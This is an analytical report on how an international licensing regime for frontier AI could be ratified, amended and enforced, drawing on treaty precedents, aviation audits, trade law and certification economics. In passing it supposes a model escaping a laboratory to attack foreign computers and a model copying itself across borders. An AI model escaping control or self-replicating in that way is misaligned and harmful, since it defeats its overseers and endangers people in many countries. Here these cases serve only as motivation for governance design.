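An agreement that a president joins alone is also easier to leave. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. An AI licensing agreement based only on the president's powers probably could not make it a crime for an American company to release a model without permission. Congress would have to pass a law for that.

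The EU's approval of the AI convention shows how the EU approves a treaty on a subject within its exclusive powers. The European Commission sent its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), with the text of the convention, to the member states' governments on 3 June 2025. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). National governments, acting through the Council of the EU, approved the convention on 21 April, less than eleven months after the Commission sent them the text.

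The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) explains why member states did not also have to ratify the convention. The convention overlaps so much with the AI Act and other EU laws that "only the Union should become a party". But the decision also notes that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. A treaty on licensing frontier models might well deal with security, in which case all 27 member states might have to approve it separately, some by votes in more than one parliamentary chamber.

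In China, the cabinet sends an important treaty to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which decides whether to ratify. The president then carries out the decision. The cabinet can approve less important agreements itself. The Standing Committee hardly ever rejects a government proposal, so in practice the Communist Party's leaders decide. They could get a treaty approved within weeks if they wanted to, but they can also leave it pending. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the legislature has had it for more than two decades without approving it.

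### What "all countries must ratify" could mean

Glenn's condition could mean that the treaty cannot legally take effect until every country has joined, that it would not work without them all, or only that universal membership would be good.

As a legal claim, it is wrong for almost any treaty that governments would actually write. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that is silent on the matter starts only when all the states that negotiated it have agreed to be bound. Even this default leaves out countries that took no part in the negotiations, and the drafters of large treaties nearly always replace it with a condition of their own:

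| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention on civil aviation (1944) | Any 26 ratifications | In force since 1947; now 193 parties |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | 11 ratifications, from parties with at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the listed chemicals | In force since 1989; every UN member had joined by 2009 |
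| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Ratification by all 44 states named in an annex | Not in force |

The test-ban treaty can take effect only after 44 listed states ratify it. All 44 had taken part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The condition was meant to keep the treaty from taking effect until every country that might be able to build a bomb had joined, but it also gave each of the 44 a veto. India objected to the condition during the negotiations and has never signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left the treaty nine ratifications short.

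The treaty has still had some effect. Its preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors that has detected North Korea's nuclear tests, and from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country known to have conducted a nuclear test explosion. But the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. An AI treaty stuck at the same stage might have an observatory to follow the technology but no power to require licences.

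The Montreal Protocol's drafters concentrated on the main consumers of ozone-depleting chemicals, which had to be in from the start. A state that used almost none could join late without doing much damage. The protocol began with about thirty parties. They restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, and in 1990 they also agreed to pay into a fund to help poorer members switch to substitutes. Staying out became less attractive each year, and two decades later every country had joined.

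A licensing treaty could copy this condition by requiring, say, ten ratifications from countries that together host two thirds of the computing power suitable for training frontier models. The United States hosts so much of this computing power that the treaty probably couldn't take effect without US ratification. It might take effect without China, though, so drafters who considered both countries essential would have to name them. They would also have to agree on how to measure computing power, which is harder to count than tonnes of a chemical because companies do not disclose all the hardware they own.

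Glenn has a good reply. The ozone layer could tolerate a few small countries outside the protocol because each added little to the damage, but a single dangerous model developed in a country with no licensing could harm people everywhere. This is the best argument for universal membership, and it becomes stronger as training gets cheaper and more countries can afford it. It supports getting every country to join eventually, but not delaying the treaty's entry into force until they do. During that delay, developers in all the willing countries could work without a licence too.

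### The odds of getting everyone

Requiring unanimity can make a treaty unlikely to take effect even when each state is likely to ratify it. Suppose each of *n* required states ratifies with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them ratify is *p*ⁿ. With 44 states and a probability of 0.95 each, that chance is about 0.10. With all 193 UN members and a probability of 0.99 each, it is about 0.14. For an even chance of getting all 193, each would have to be about 99.6% likely to ratify.

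A condition like the Chicago Convention's is much easier to meet. If each of 52 states had only a 60% chance of ratifying, at least 26 would ratify about 95% of the time.

These figures are only illustrations, because the formula treats states' decisions as independent and they are not. Pakistan is unlikely to give up nuclear tests unless India does, and the United States and China would probably watch each other just as closely over AI. When states tend to make the same choice, the chance that they all ratify is higher than the formula gives. If all 44 followed a single leader that had a 95% chance of joining, the chance that all of them joined would also be 95%.

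The states are not equally willing to ratify either, and this may make the formula too optimistic. If one required state has only a 5% chance of ratifying, the treaty's chance of taking effect can't be above 5%, however keen the other 43 are. A unanimity rule also lets the last state to ratify demand money, exemptions or concessions on some unrelated matter, because it knows that everyone else is waiting for it.

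### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The AI convention's condition for entering into force is modest, but more than two years after opening for signature, the convention was still some way from meeting it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed only the EU's ratification.

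Some websites have wrongly reported that the treaty is in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) said the treaty had passed the threshold and would take effect on 1 November 2025. It listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. The Dutch register shows no ratification from any of the three, and France has not signed in its own name.

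The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. So far it has one, from the EU, which is not a member. Because the EU joined on behalf of its 27 countries, the three will have to come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. The EU may ask for its countries to join separately if it doesn't get 27 votes in the meetings of the parties, but the parties will not settle the voting rules until the convention is in force. If the other four ratifications had all arrived on 5 December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

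Switzerland shows why ratification takes so long even when a government is willing. Its cabinet decided in February 2025 to ratify, but first wants to change Swiss law on matters such as transparency and data protection. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* said the public would be consulted on a draft by the end of 2026. The Swiss communications office, OFCOM, has since moved the consultation to spring 2027 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Parliament must then consider the bill.

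The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) requires neither audits nor licences. Each party must take measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include testing before first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". Each party must also consider whether to ban certain uses, and needs an independent body to oversee compliance. A government could meet these duties with a licensing scheme, and the convention allows stricter protection than it requires, but a lighter law would also be enough.

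The convention also leaves out much of what a frontier licence would have to cover:

- It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.
- It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's main duties to private companies or to deal with them through "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second.

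Membership is also restricted. China took no part in the negotiations, so it cannot sign on its own initiative. Under the final clauses published by the Council of Europe, the Council could invite China to join once the convention is in force, but only with the consent of every party. A single party could therefore keep out one of the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, even though the preamble calls for a "globally applicable" framework.

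An AI treaty need not be this slow. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Their treaty needed only those three ratifications, and it entered into force about two months after they signed it. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The Cuban missile crisis less than a year earlier had given the governments a strong reason to hurry. France and China refused to join, and both tested weapons in the atmosphere later in the 1960s and in the 1970s, but the treaty ended atmospheric tests by the countries that had carried out most of them.

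### Changing the rules without ratifying again

A licensing treaty would need frequent changes, because the tests that auditors use for one generation of models may be useless for the next. The Council of Europe's AI convention would be a poor template because any amendment needs approval from the Council's Committee of Ministers and then acceptance by every party. If each of 20 parties independently had a 95% chance of accepting an amendment, all 20 would accept it only about 36% of the time.

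Many technical treaties speed up amendments by putting the details in an annex and using *tacit acceptance*, under which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object, so a government that does nothing doesn't block it. Governments adopted this method for the main treaty on ship safety in 1974. Under the previous version, two thirds of the parties had to actively accept each amendment, and it proved impossible to bring amendments into force within a reasonable time. Now a change to most of the technical rules takes effect unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant shipping. The UN's vehicle regulations and the technical annexes of the Chicago Convention use versions of the same method.

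Another method is a framework convention with later protocols, which Glenn's expert panel proposed for AGI in 2025. This lets governments start before they agree on everything. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, followed a 1985 convention that committed countries to little more than research and cooperation. But a protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so each new protocol requires another round of domestic approval. The AI convention's preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, and a protocol on licensing frontier models could in principle be one.

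Parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote to phase out a listed chemical sooner, and the decision binds even those that voted against it. Adding a new group of chemicals is slower because it requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify. The parties agreed in 2016 to add HFCs, a group of gases that warm the climate, but the United States didn't ratify the change until 2022.

A licensing treaty could divide its rules in a similar way. The main text would require licenses for models above a certain level of capability, and an annex would name the approved test methods, perhaps by citing a specific edition of an ISO standard. If the parties adopted a new edition in January and had six months to object, it could bind them by August. The AI convention's rules would not allow this, because a delay in one country's parliament can hold up a change for every party.

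Tacit acceptance weakens democratic control, because officials can change a country's obligations without a new vote in its parliament. This seems acceptable for test methods. It is more doubtful for the capability threshold, which determines who needs permission at all, and a legislature might insist on keeping the threshold in the main text. The threshold could then go out of date, as the test methods would have if they had been put there.

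Even six months may be too long if testers discover a dangerous ability that nobody had put on the list. Drug control has a faster procedure that could serve as a precedent. Under the UN's 1961 convention on narcotic drugs, the World Health Organization can recommend controls on a new substance, and a commission of governments votes on them. The decision takes effect for each party as soon as that party receives official notice. Governments accept this partly because they trust the WHO's scientists to recognise a dangerous drug, and they would need similar confidence in whoever tested the models.

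## Licensing across borders without universal ratification

A country that refuses to ratify a treaty may still follow other countries' rules if it wants to sell to them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a licensing system based on this incentive. A few countries could start it without a treaty, and the others would have commercial reasons to join.

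Under a proposal called *jurisdictional certification*, an international body, the International AI Organization (IAIO), would certify countries rather than companies or models. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them. Certified countries would license their own developers, ban imports that contain AI from uncertified countries, and restrict exports to those countries of important inputs such as specialised chips.

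Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence:

- one for each model trained with more than, for example, 10^24 operations, for which the developer would have to submit its plans before training;
- one for the developer itself, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules;
- one for each data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, which could not provide computing power to unlicensed developers.

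A developer trying to avoid a licence would therefore also need a data centre that was too small to need one or whose operator was willing to break the law.

The IAIO could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership. It would not need treaty powers, because each country would put the licences and trade bans into its own law. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months of a summit, but more than three years later no such organisation exists.

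### Three imaginary countries

Suppose Alba has several frontier developers, a chip maker and a large market. Brenna is small and buys AI for its hospitals and car factories but develops none. Corda has one frontier developer and refuses to join.

Alba sets up a regulator, and the IAIO certifies the country after examining its laws and its ability to enforce them. Brenna can't afford a team of specialists, so it asks the IAIO to monitor its data centres and keeps only the power to punish violations. The IAIO certifies Brenna too.

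Corda's developer then trains a model without a licence. It can sell the model at home but not in Alba or Brenna. A carmaker in Brenna buys a licensed model for its dashboards instead, because it could not export cars containing the unlicensed one to Alba. Alba's chip maker also has to stop supplying Corda, which will delay the developer's next model unless it finds chips elsewhere.

The pressure on Corda to join depends on the size of the members' markets. Say its developer could earn $3 billion a year at home, $6 billion in Alba and $1 billion in Brenna, and that meeting the standards would cost it $2 billion. If Brenna were the only member, the developer would lose $1 billion by staying out, less than it would spend to comply. If Alba were also a member, the developer would lose $7 billion and would probably lobby its government to join. So the scheme needs at least one large market from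 the start, but nothing close to the universal ratification that Glenn wanted.

Alba might let others punish Corda while it keeps buying Corda's cheap AI. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest a stronger version, in which a country must impose the trade bans to keep its own certificate. Enforcement then becomes the default, and members would have to act together to avoid it. But they acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch, and that others could abandon it if one important market left.

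### How aviation deals with weak regulators

The main model for the IAIO is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose 193 member states agree on minimum standards for aircraft, pilots and airlines and report where their own rules differ. As with vehicle approvals, states must recognise each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licences, provided the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards.

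ICAO has audited governments since 1999 to check whether they enforce these standards, and scores each on how fully it has implemented an effective safety oversight system. The figures come from ICAO (2025), its July 2026 announcement and its *USOAP Insight* (2026).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| States audited by the end of 2024 | 187 of 193 |
| Audited states scoring at least 60% | 133 |
| World average score | 67.7% at the end of 2024, 69% in 2025 |
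| Significant safety concerns unresolved at the end of 2024 | 9, in six states |
| Audit programme in 2025 | 20 activities, 7 postponements |
| Problems found and closed in 2025 | 2,862 found, 985 closed |

ICAO had audited all but six states, which were either very small or, like Yemen and Somalia, dangerous to visit. But the audits are slow. ICAO carried out 36 full audits and six partial ones between 2022 and 2024, or about 14 a year. At that pace it would need about 13 years to cover all 187 states, although it also checks some corrections between audits. Shipping has a similar programme, and IMO (2026) reports that its first cycle of compulsory audits, covering 168 states, took ten years.

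An AI regulator's rating would go out of date much sooner. The IAIO would have fewer countries to visit, since few have large AI data centres, but it would probably struggle with the same weaknesses. Governments score worst on resolving the safety problems they find, ongoing surveillance and having enough qualified staff. They find it even harder to hire experts on frontier models than aircraft inspectors.

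ICAO cannot ban aircraft, so individual countries impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether other governments supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards and puts those that fail in Category 2. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country that already fly to the United States may continue at current levels under closer surveillance, but may not expand. Airlines that don't yet fly there may not start, unless they hire aircraft and crew from a properly supervised airline.

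Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. The FAA sent experts several times to help fix the problems, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). Thailand waited more than nine years, until April 2025, to regain the top rating, although it had resolved ICAO's most serious concern in 2017, according to The Star's *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). So losing access to a large market can push a government to improve, but not necessarily quickly.

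The two systems can also disagree. At the end of 2024, ICAO had an unresolved safety concern about Ecuador, but the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) gave Ecuador the top rating the following April. The countries then in Category 2 were Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of small Caribbean states. None was one of America's main trading partners, though the FAA does sometimes downgrade one, as it did with Mexico.

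An AI scheme could copy the FAA's freeze. If a country lost its certificate, members could let its existing models stay on sale but refuse new ones. Hospitals and banks would avoid losing a system overnight, which happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026, but the country's developers would still fall behind within months.

Even a good regulator can approve an unsafe product. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and authorities elsewhere relied heavily on its work. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did. An AI scheme would likewise need to let a certified country suspend a model licensed by another country without waiting for the IAIO.

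It is hard to say how much the audits have improved safety. Trager and colleagues point out that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew several thousandfold, but aircraft and pilot training also improved greatly over that period. ICAO itself calls its audits one of several causes of the fall in fatal accidents since 1999.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, is a closer precedent in one respect, because governments created it without a treaty. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat those countries with more suspicion. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But as Trager and colleagues note, nobody can measure money laundering well enough to know whether it fell.

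### Where AI differs from aircraft

Jurisdictional certification relies on every developer needing access to the members' markets. A company that sells to foreign businesses needs it, but a laboratory that works for its own government may not, and a developer in a very large country might earn enough at home. The government ultimately decides whether to join, and it may value independence or military advantage more than its developer's exports. In the example, Corda's developer would gain $5 billion a year if the country joined, but Corda's generals might think keeping inspectors out is worth more than that.

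The scheme also assumes that members can check imports. Officials can stop an aircraft when it lands, but a person in Alba can use Corda's chatbot through a browser. Alba could order app stores, payment companies and internet providers to block it, which would stop most businesses but not a determined individual. Such blocking might deprive Corda's developer of most of its foreign income, but it would do much less to protect Alba from someone who wanted to use the model for an attack.

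Trager and colleagues want the import rule to cover AI used in developing a product as well as AI that runs inside it. This seems nearly unenforceable. If a software company in Brenna used Corda's model to write part of a program, the finished program might show no sign of it. A rule limited to AI that runs inside a product or service would miss some uses, but inspectors could at least ask the seller which model the product or service contains and test the answer.

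*Open weights* are the hardest case. If Corda's developer publishes its model's weights for free, it has few sales to lose, and people in Alba can run the model on their own computers. Alba can forbid companies to use the model but can't recall the copies. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls would have to evolve, but they don't explain how. The restriction on chips would still work to some extent, because it makes the next model harder to train.

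Secret training is easier at a small scale than at the frontier. A thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 could manage in training, would reach 10^24 operations, the proposed threshold for a model licence, in about 29 days. A data centre of that size would be just small enough not to need its own licence. The same chips would take about 79 years to reach 10^27 operations, so a developer training a model at that scale would need a much larger site, which satellites and electricity records are more likely to reveal. Members would have to keep lowering both thresholds as training methods improved.

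The scheme also exempts national security systems. It covers only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military ones. They argue that civilian rules are easier to agree on and that the serious risks will probably appear first in private companies. However, a government could classify a training run as military and later let the developer sell the resulting model. The IAIO could reduce this risk by requiring a licence before any model, whatever its origin, went on civilian sale, but it still couldn't inspect a model that the military kept for its own use.

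Finally, members have to be willing to punish each other. Expelling Brenna would do the other members little harm, but expelling Alba would cut them off from most of the best models and chips, so they might overlook violations by Alba that they wouldn't accept from Brenna. Making enforcement a condition of certification doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide that Alba has failed its audit. To keep powerful countries in the scheme, Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for those with the most advanced AI industries, which would give Alba a say in that decision.

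### Would trade law allow the bans?

World Trade Organization rules generally forbid import bans and discrimination between members, but allow exceptions for measures necessary to protect life or health. According to Trager and colleagues, WTO judges decide whether a measure is necessary by considering how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. They think effective controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass. A ban on a model that anyone can download might not be effective enough.

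The most relevant precedent is a WTO dispute over shrimp. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets, and four Asian countries complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way the United States applied it. The United States had demanded that other countries adopt essentially its own rules, had negotiated seriously with only some of them, and had excluded even shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the country was uncertified. It then accepted foreign programmes that were comparably effective, allowed individual shipments of turtle-safe shrimp, and made a serious effort to negotiate. The Appellate Body approved the revised ban in 2001.

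This is encouraging for jurisdictional certification, but it suggests that members would have to let a careful developer in an uncertified country prove that its own model was safe. Corda's developer could then enter Alba's market without Corda changing its laws. The scheme would be fairer to the developer and put less pressure on Corda's government.

The agreement on services has similar exceptions, and these matter more for chatbots. In a 2005 ruling on online gambling, judges accepted that the United States could restrict foreign betting websites to protect public morals, but found it had not shown that it applied the same restrictions to domestic companies that took bets on horse races. A country that barred unlicensed foreign models while tolerating unlicensed domestic ones would have the same problem.

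Governments could also invoke the exception for essential security interests, which lets a country take action "it considers necessary". WTO panels have read the exception more narrowly than that phrase suggests. In 2022, one panel rejected the United States' use of it to defend steel tariffs because there was no war or comparable emergency. The exception might cover restrictions during an AI crisis, but it is a weak basis for a permanent licensing scheme.

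### Agreements between the countries with frontier developers

A smaller group of countries could agree on limits directly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and finds that most would regulate models above a threshold of training computation. The lowest threshold in the review is 10^21 operations, and the highest starting point for international regulation is 10^25, 10,000 times as many. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only an international laboratory could develop models, or a third, above which nobody could.

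Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which government AI safety institutes would set the threshold, test models during development and decide whether the risk was acceptable. If they judged it unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms could audit security and management. Unlike Trager and colleagues, Scholefield's group would ideally include military models and considers the United States and China essential members.

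A treaty between two countries needs only two ratifications and would cover the places where most frontier developers work. The main difficulty is verification, since each side would suspect the other of training in secret. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible method, followed by remote sensing, inspections, and then monitoring devices in the chips, which need more research. The most feasible methods can reveal a large data centre but not what developers are training there. To find that out, the two countries would need inspections, including some at short notice, like those available under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

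They would also have to rely on each other's test results, because neither government is likely to give foreign testers full access to its best models. American and Chinese institutes would then each be judging their own country's developers, and would be tempted to be lenient. Trager and colleagues chose national regulators for a similar reason, to keep international inspectors from learning secrets that could help rivals.

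A two-country treaty would not bind a developer in France or the United Arab Emirates. But Scholefield and colleagues point out that if the United States and China adopted the kind of trade rules that Trager and colleagues propose, other countries would have a powerful incentive to join. The leading countries could therefore reach an agreement first and then use market access to extend it to others.

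### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, China and the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI dialogue planned for November, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

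None of this limits what a developer may train or release. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Before the summit, in September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI.

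China has been much more favourable to international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and it supports a leading role for the UN. But neither government has agreed to let an international organisation decide whether its own regulator is good enough. An incident channel is still useful without that agreement, because officials would know whom to call if a model escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other.

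American chip controls give China less reason to join a jurisdictional certification scheme. The scheme promises certified countries easier access to chips, but the United States already restricts exports to China for strategic reasons. Trager and colleagues accept that certification would probably be necessary for such exports but not sufficient, so China could adopt every standard, pass every audit and still not get the chips. To make joining worthwhile, the United States would have to offer something definite in return, such as access to the American market for licensed Chinese models.

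### How this compares with the Millennium Project's agency

The Millennium Project's 2023 survey asked about a UN agency that would certify national licensing of non-military AGI. This closely resembles jurisdictional certification. In both, national authorities issue the licences, an international body judges the national system, and military AI is left out. They differ mostly in how the scheme starts and what happens to countries that refuse to take part.

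| | The Millennium Project and Glenn | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| International body | UN agency | UN agency, non-profit or public-private partnership |
| What needs a licence | Non-military AGI | Civilian frontier models, their developers and large data centres |
| Legal basis | Treaty that all countries ratify | Domestic laws, starting with a few countries |
| Enforcement | In Glenn's scenario, Interpol freezes an unlicensed AGI | Members cut off trade |
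| Checks on models | Continuous audit | Evaluation by the developer or a third party, under a national regulator |

Trager and colleagues' proposal is the more practical starting point, because any government can restrict its own imports, whereas Interpol has no power to shut down a computer system in a country that objects. Glenn's version is better suited to a model that is too dangerous for anyone to run, because a trade ban leaves Corda free to keep using its model at home. If that model could copy itself across borders or help someone start a pandemic, blocking its sale in Alba would do very little to reduce the danger.

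## What a licence would change for buyers

The carmaker in Brenna bought a licensed model because it could not legally export cars containing an unlicensed one. Glenn's 2023 list includes the broader claim that licensing would affect purchases in general. A ban on unlicensed models would have that effect, but buyers might also prefer a licensed model when the law lets them choose, because they can't check for themselves how safe a model is.

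Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that a public agency wanted to compare AI translation products in a competitive tender, but one vendor refused to say how accurate its product was because the figure was proprietary. The agency could at least have asked bilingual staff to check some translations. A buyer would find it much harder to learn whether a model will leak confidential files under attack, and a year without an incident may only mean that nobody has attacked it.

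### A market with and without a label

The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example. Suppose 100 AI systems are on sale, 50 safe and 50 unsafe. A safe system is worth $100,000 to a buyer and costs $80,000 to supply. An unsafe one costs $30,000 to supply and is worth only $40,000 to a buyer, because it will probably cause the buyer some losses.

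Buyers who can't tell safe systems from unsafe ones will pay no more than the average value, $70,000. At that price, safe developers lose $10,000 on every sale and eventually leave the market. Buyers then realise that only unsafe systems remain, and the price falls to $40,000. A buyer willing to pay $90,000 for a safe system can no longer find one.

Now suppose a certifier charges $5,000 for a test and labels only the safe systems. Unlabelled systems sell for $40,000, while a labelled system sells for $100,000. The developer of a labelled system makes a $15,000 profit, so the label brings safe developers back into the market.

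An unsafe developer would gain far more than $5,000 from the label, so it has a strong reason to try to get one. The table shows what happens if some succeed, assuming that buyers know how many:

| Unsafe systems with the label | Price of a labelled system | Safe developer's result per sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | $100,000 | $15,000 profit |
| 10 of 50 | $90,000 | $5,000 profit |
| 17 of 50 | about $84,800 | about $200 loss |
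| 50 of 50 | $70,000 | $15,000 loss |

The price is the average value of all labelled systems. If *n* unsafe systems have the label, it is (50 × $100,000 + *n* × $40,000) ÷ (50 + *n*). Once a third of the unsafe systems get the label, safe developers lose money again and the market unravels as before. If buyers don't know that some labelled systems are unsafe, they go on paying $100,000, and some of them get a system worth $40,000. Those buyers might have been better off without a label, since they would have been suspicious.

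ISO/IEC 42001 is vulnerable to this because it certifies a company's management, so a well-organised developer of an unsafe model could obtain a certificate.

If a licensing authority banned all 50 unsafe systems, every buyer would get a safe one without reading a certificate. But a buyer with a low-risk use, who would have been content with a $40,000 system, would have to pay more or go without. And if every system on sale has a licence, buyers can't use the licence to choose between them. A hospital that wanted more than the legal minimum would still need certificates or tests of its own.

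### How approval reaches a purchase

There are several routes by which an official or private approval can influence what people buy. Most of them already work with voluntary certificates.

| Route | Why the buyer cares | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unapproved products | Selling or using them is unlawful | Usually, but a law can require an audit instead |
| Public procurement | The tender requires approval or awards points for it | No |
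| Large firms' supplier rules | A supplier without approval loses the contract | No |
| Insurance | Cover is cheaper with approval, or unavailable without it | No |
| Liability | Approval helps to show that the buyer took care | No, but a licence may carry more weight |

New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). The city does not approve the tools, and its law sets no maximum for bias, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

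Compliance appears to be weak. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Wright and colleagues, found 18 published audits among 391 employers. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that strongly influence a decision. A licence would be harder to avoid in this way because the authority would deal with a few developers rather than thousands of employers who each decide whether the rule applies to them.

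Large firms can impose a standard without any law. In 1999, Ford told its suppliers to have their factories certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, by mid-2003. Microsoft has asked some of its suppliers of AI systems for sensitive uses to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification. A small software firm that sells mainly to Microsoft may feel as bound by that request as by a government rule.

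A licence would affect buyers' liability more indirectly. If a hospital's AI system harms a patient, the hospital will want to show that it chose the system carefully, and a certificate is some evidence of that. Colorado's AI Act, as legislators passed it in 2024, went further by giving a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation themselves and otherwise followed ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's risk framework or an equivalent.

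A licence can also make buyers worse off in court. The US Supreme Court decided in 2008 that patients generally could not sue the maker of a high-risk medical device under state law over a design that the FDA had approved. If an AI licence had the same effect, customers who bought a system with a government's assurance might be unable to sue its developer. Legislators would need to decide explicitly in the licensing law whether customers could still sue.

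### Do certificates increase sales because they improve quality?

Older ISO standards provide decades of evidence on how certification affects companies. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, some that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, and similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters also had faster growth in sales and employment. Matching similar companies makes the comparison fairer, but it can't remove every difference. For example, a company might seek certification because it is already planning to expand.

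Even if certification causes the growth, the reason may not be better quality. Terlaak and King (2006) followed American factories over 11 years and found that they grew faster after certification to ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001. Improvements in how the factories operated did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about their suppliers, as one would expect from Akerlof's argument.

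The same pattern could appear if large customers refused to deal with uncertified suppliers. In either case, a factory could win orders without improving anything, and it would take some of those orders from competitors whose products were just as good. This is a good reason for a company to get certified, but a much weaker reason for a government to encourage certification, because sales figures alone can't show whether anyone is safer.

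ISO 14001 allows a better test, because regulators keep their own records of which factories break pollution rules. Potoski and Prakash studied compliance with air pollution rules at 3,709 American facilities, 151 of which were certified. They estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

That estimate depends heavily on the statistical adjustment for which facilities chose to join. The reported averages for the two groups were only about one percentage point apart, 11.4% of the time for certified facilities and 12.5% for the rest. The adjustment may well be right, because facilities with a middling record were the most likely to join, and a simple comparison would then hide some of the benefit. But 151 certified facilities is a small sample for such an adjustment. A companion paper, *Covenants with weak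 swords* (2005), also found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than others.

Evidence from Mexico is less encouraging. *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?* (Blackman, 2011) used records of more than 80,000 facilities, 298 of them certified to ISO 14001. Plants that the environmental regulator had recently fined were more likely to get a certificate, but the regulator went on to fine certified plants just as often as similar plants without one. Certification seems to have attracted plants under pressure but made little lasting difference to their behaviour.

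Enforcement may explain the difference between the two countries. An American facility that found a violation through its management system had good reason to fix it before an inspector arrived, whereas environmental agencies in developing countries often lack the staff and political support to enforce their rules. Potoski and Prakash did not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if compulsory rules were weaker. Since frontier developers mostly set their own limits, the Mexican result may be the better guide to what an AI management certificate would achieve on its own.

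In an American study by King and colleagues, which Blackman also cites, plants that adopted an environmental management system reduced their toxic emissions, but having the system audited and certified does not seem to have reduced them further. A buyer could still use the certificate to find plants with such a system.

### What public buyers of AI ask for

Governments buy a lot of software, so they could influence AI developers without passing a law that binds anyone else. Faveri and colleagues call this the "power of the purse", as opposed to the "power of the pen". American states and cities have used it very little for AI safety. According to the Federation of American Scientists, agencies might not ask whether a vendor has tested for bias or how a model reaches its decisions, and they usually lack the capacity to assess the risks.

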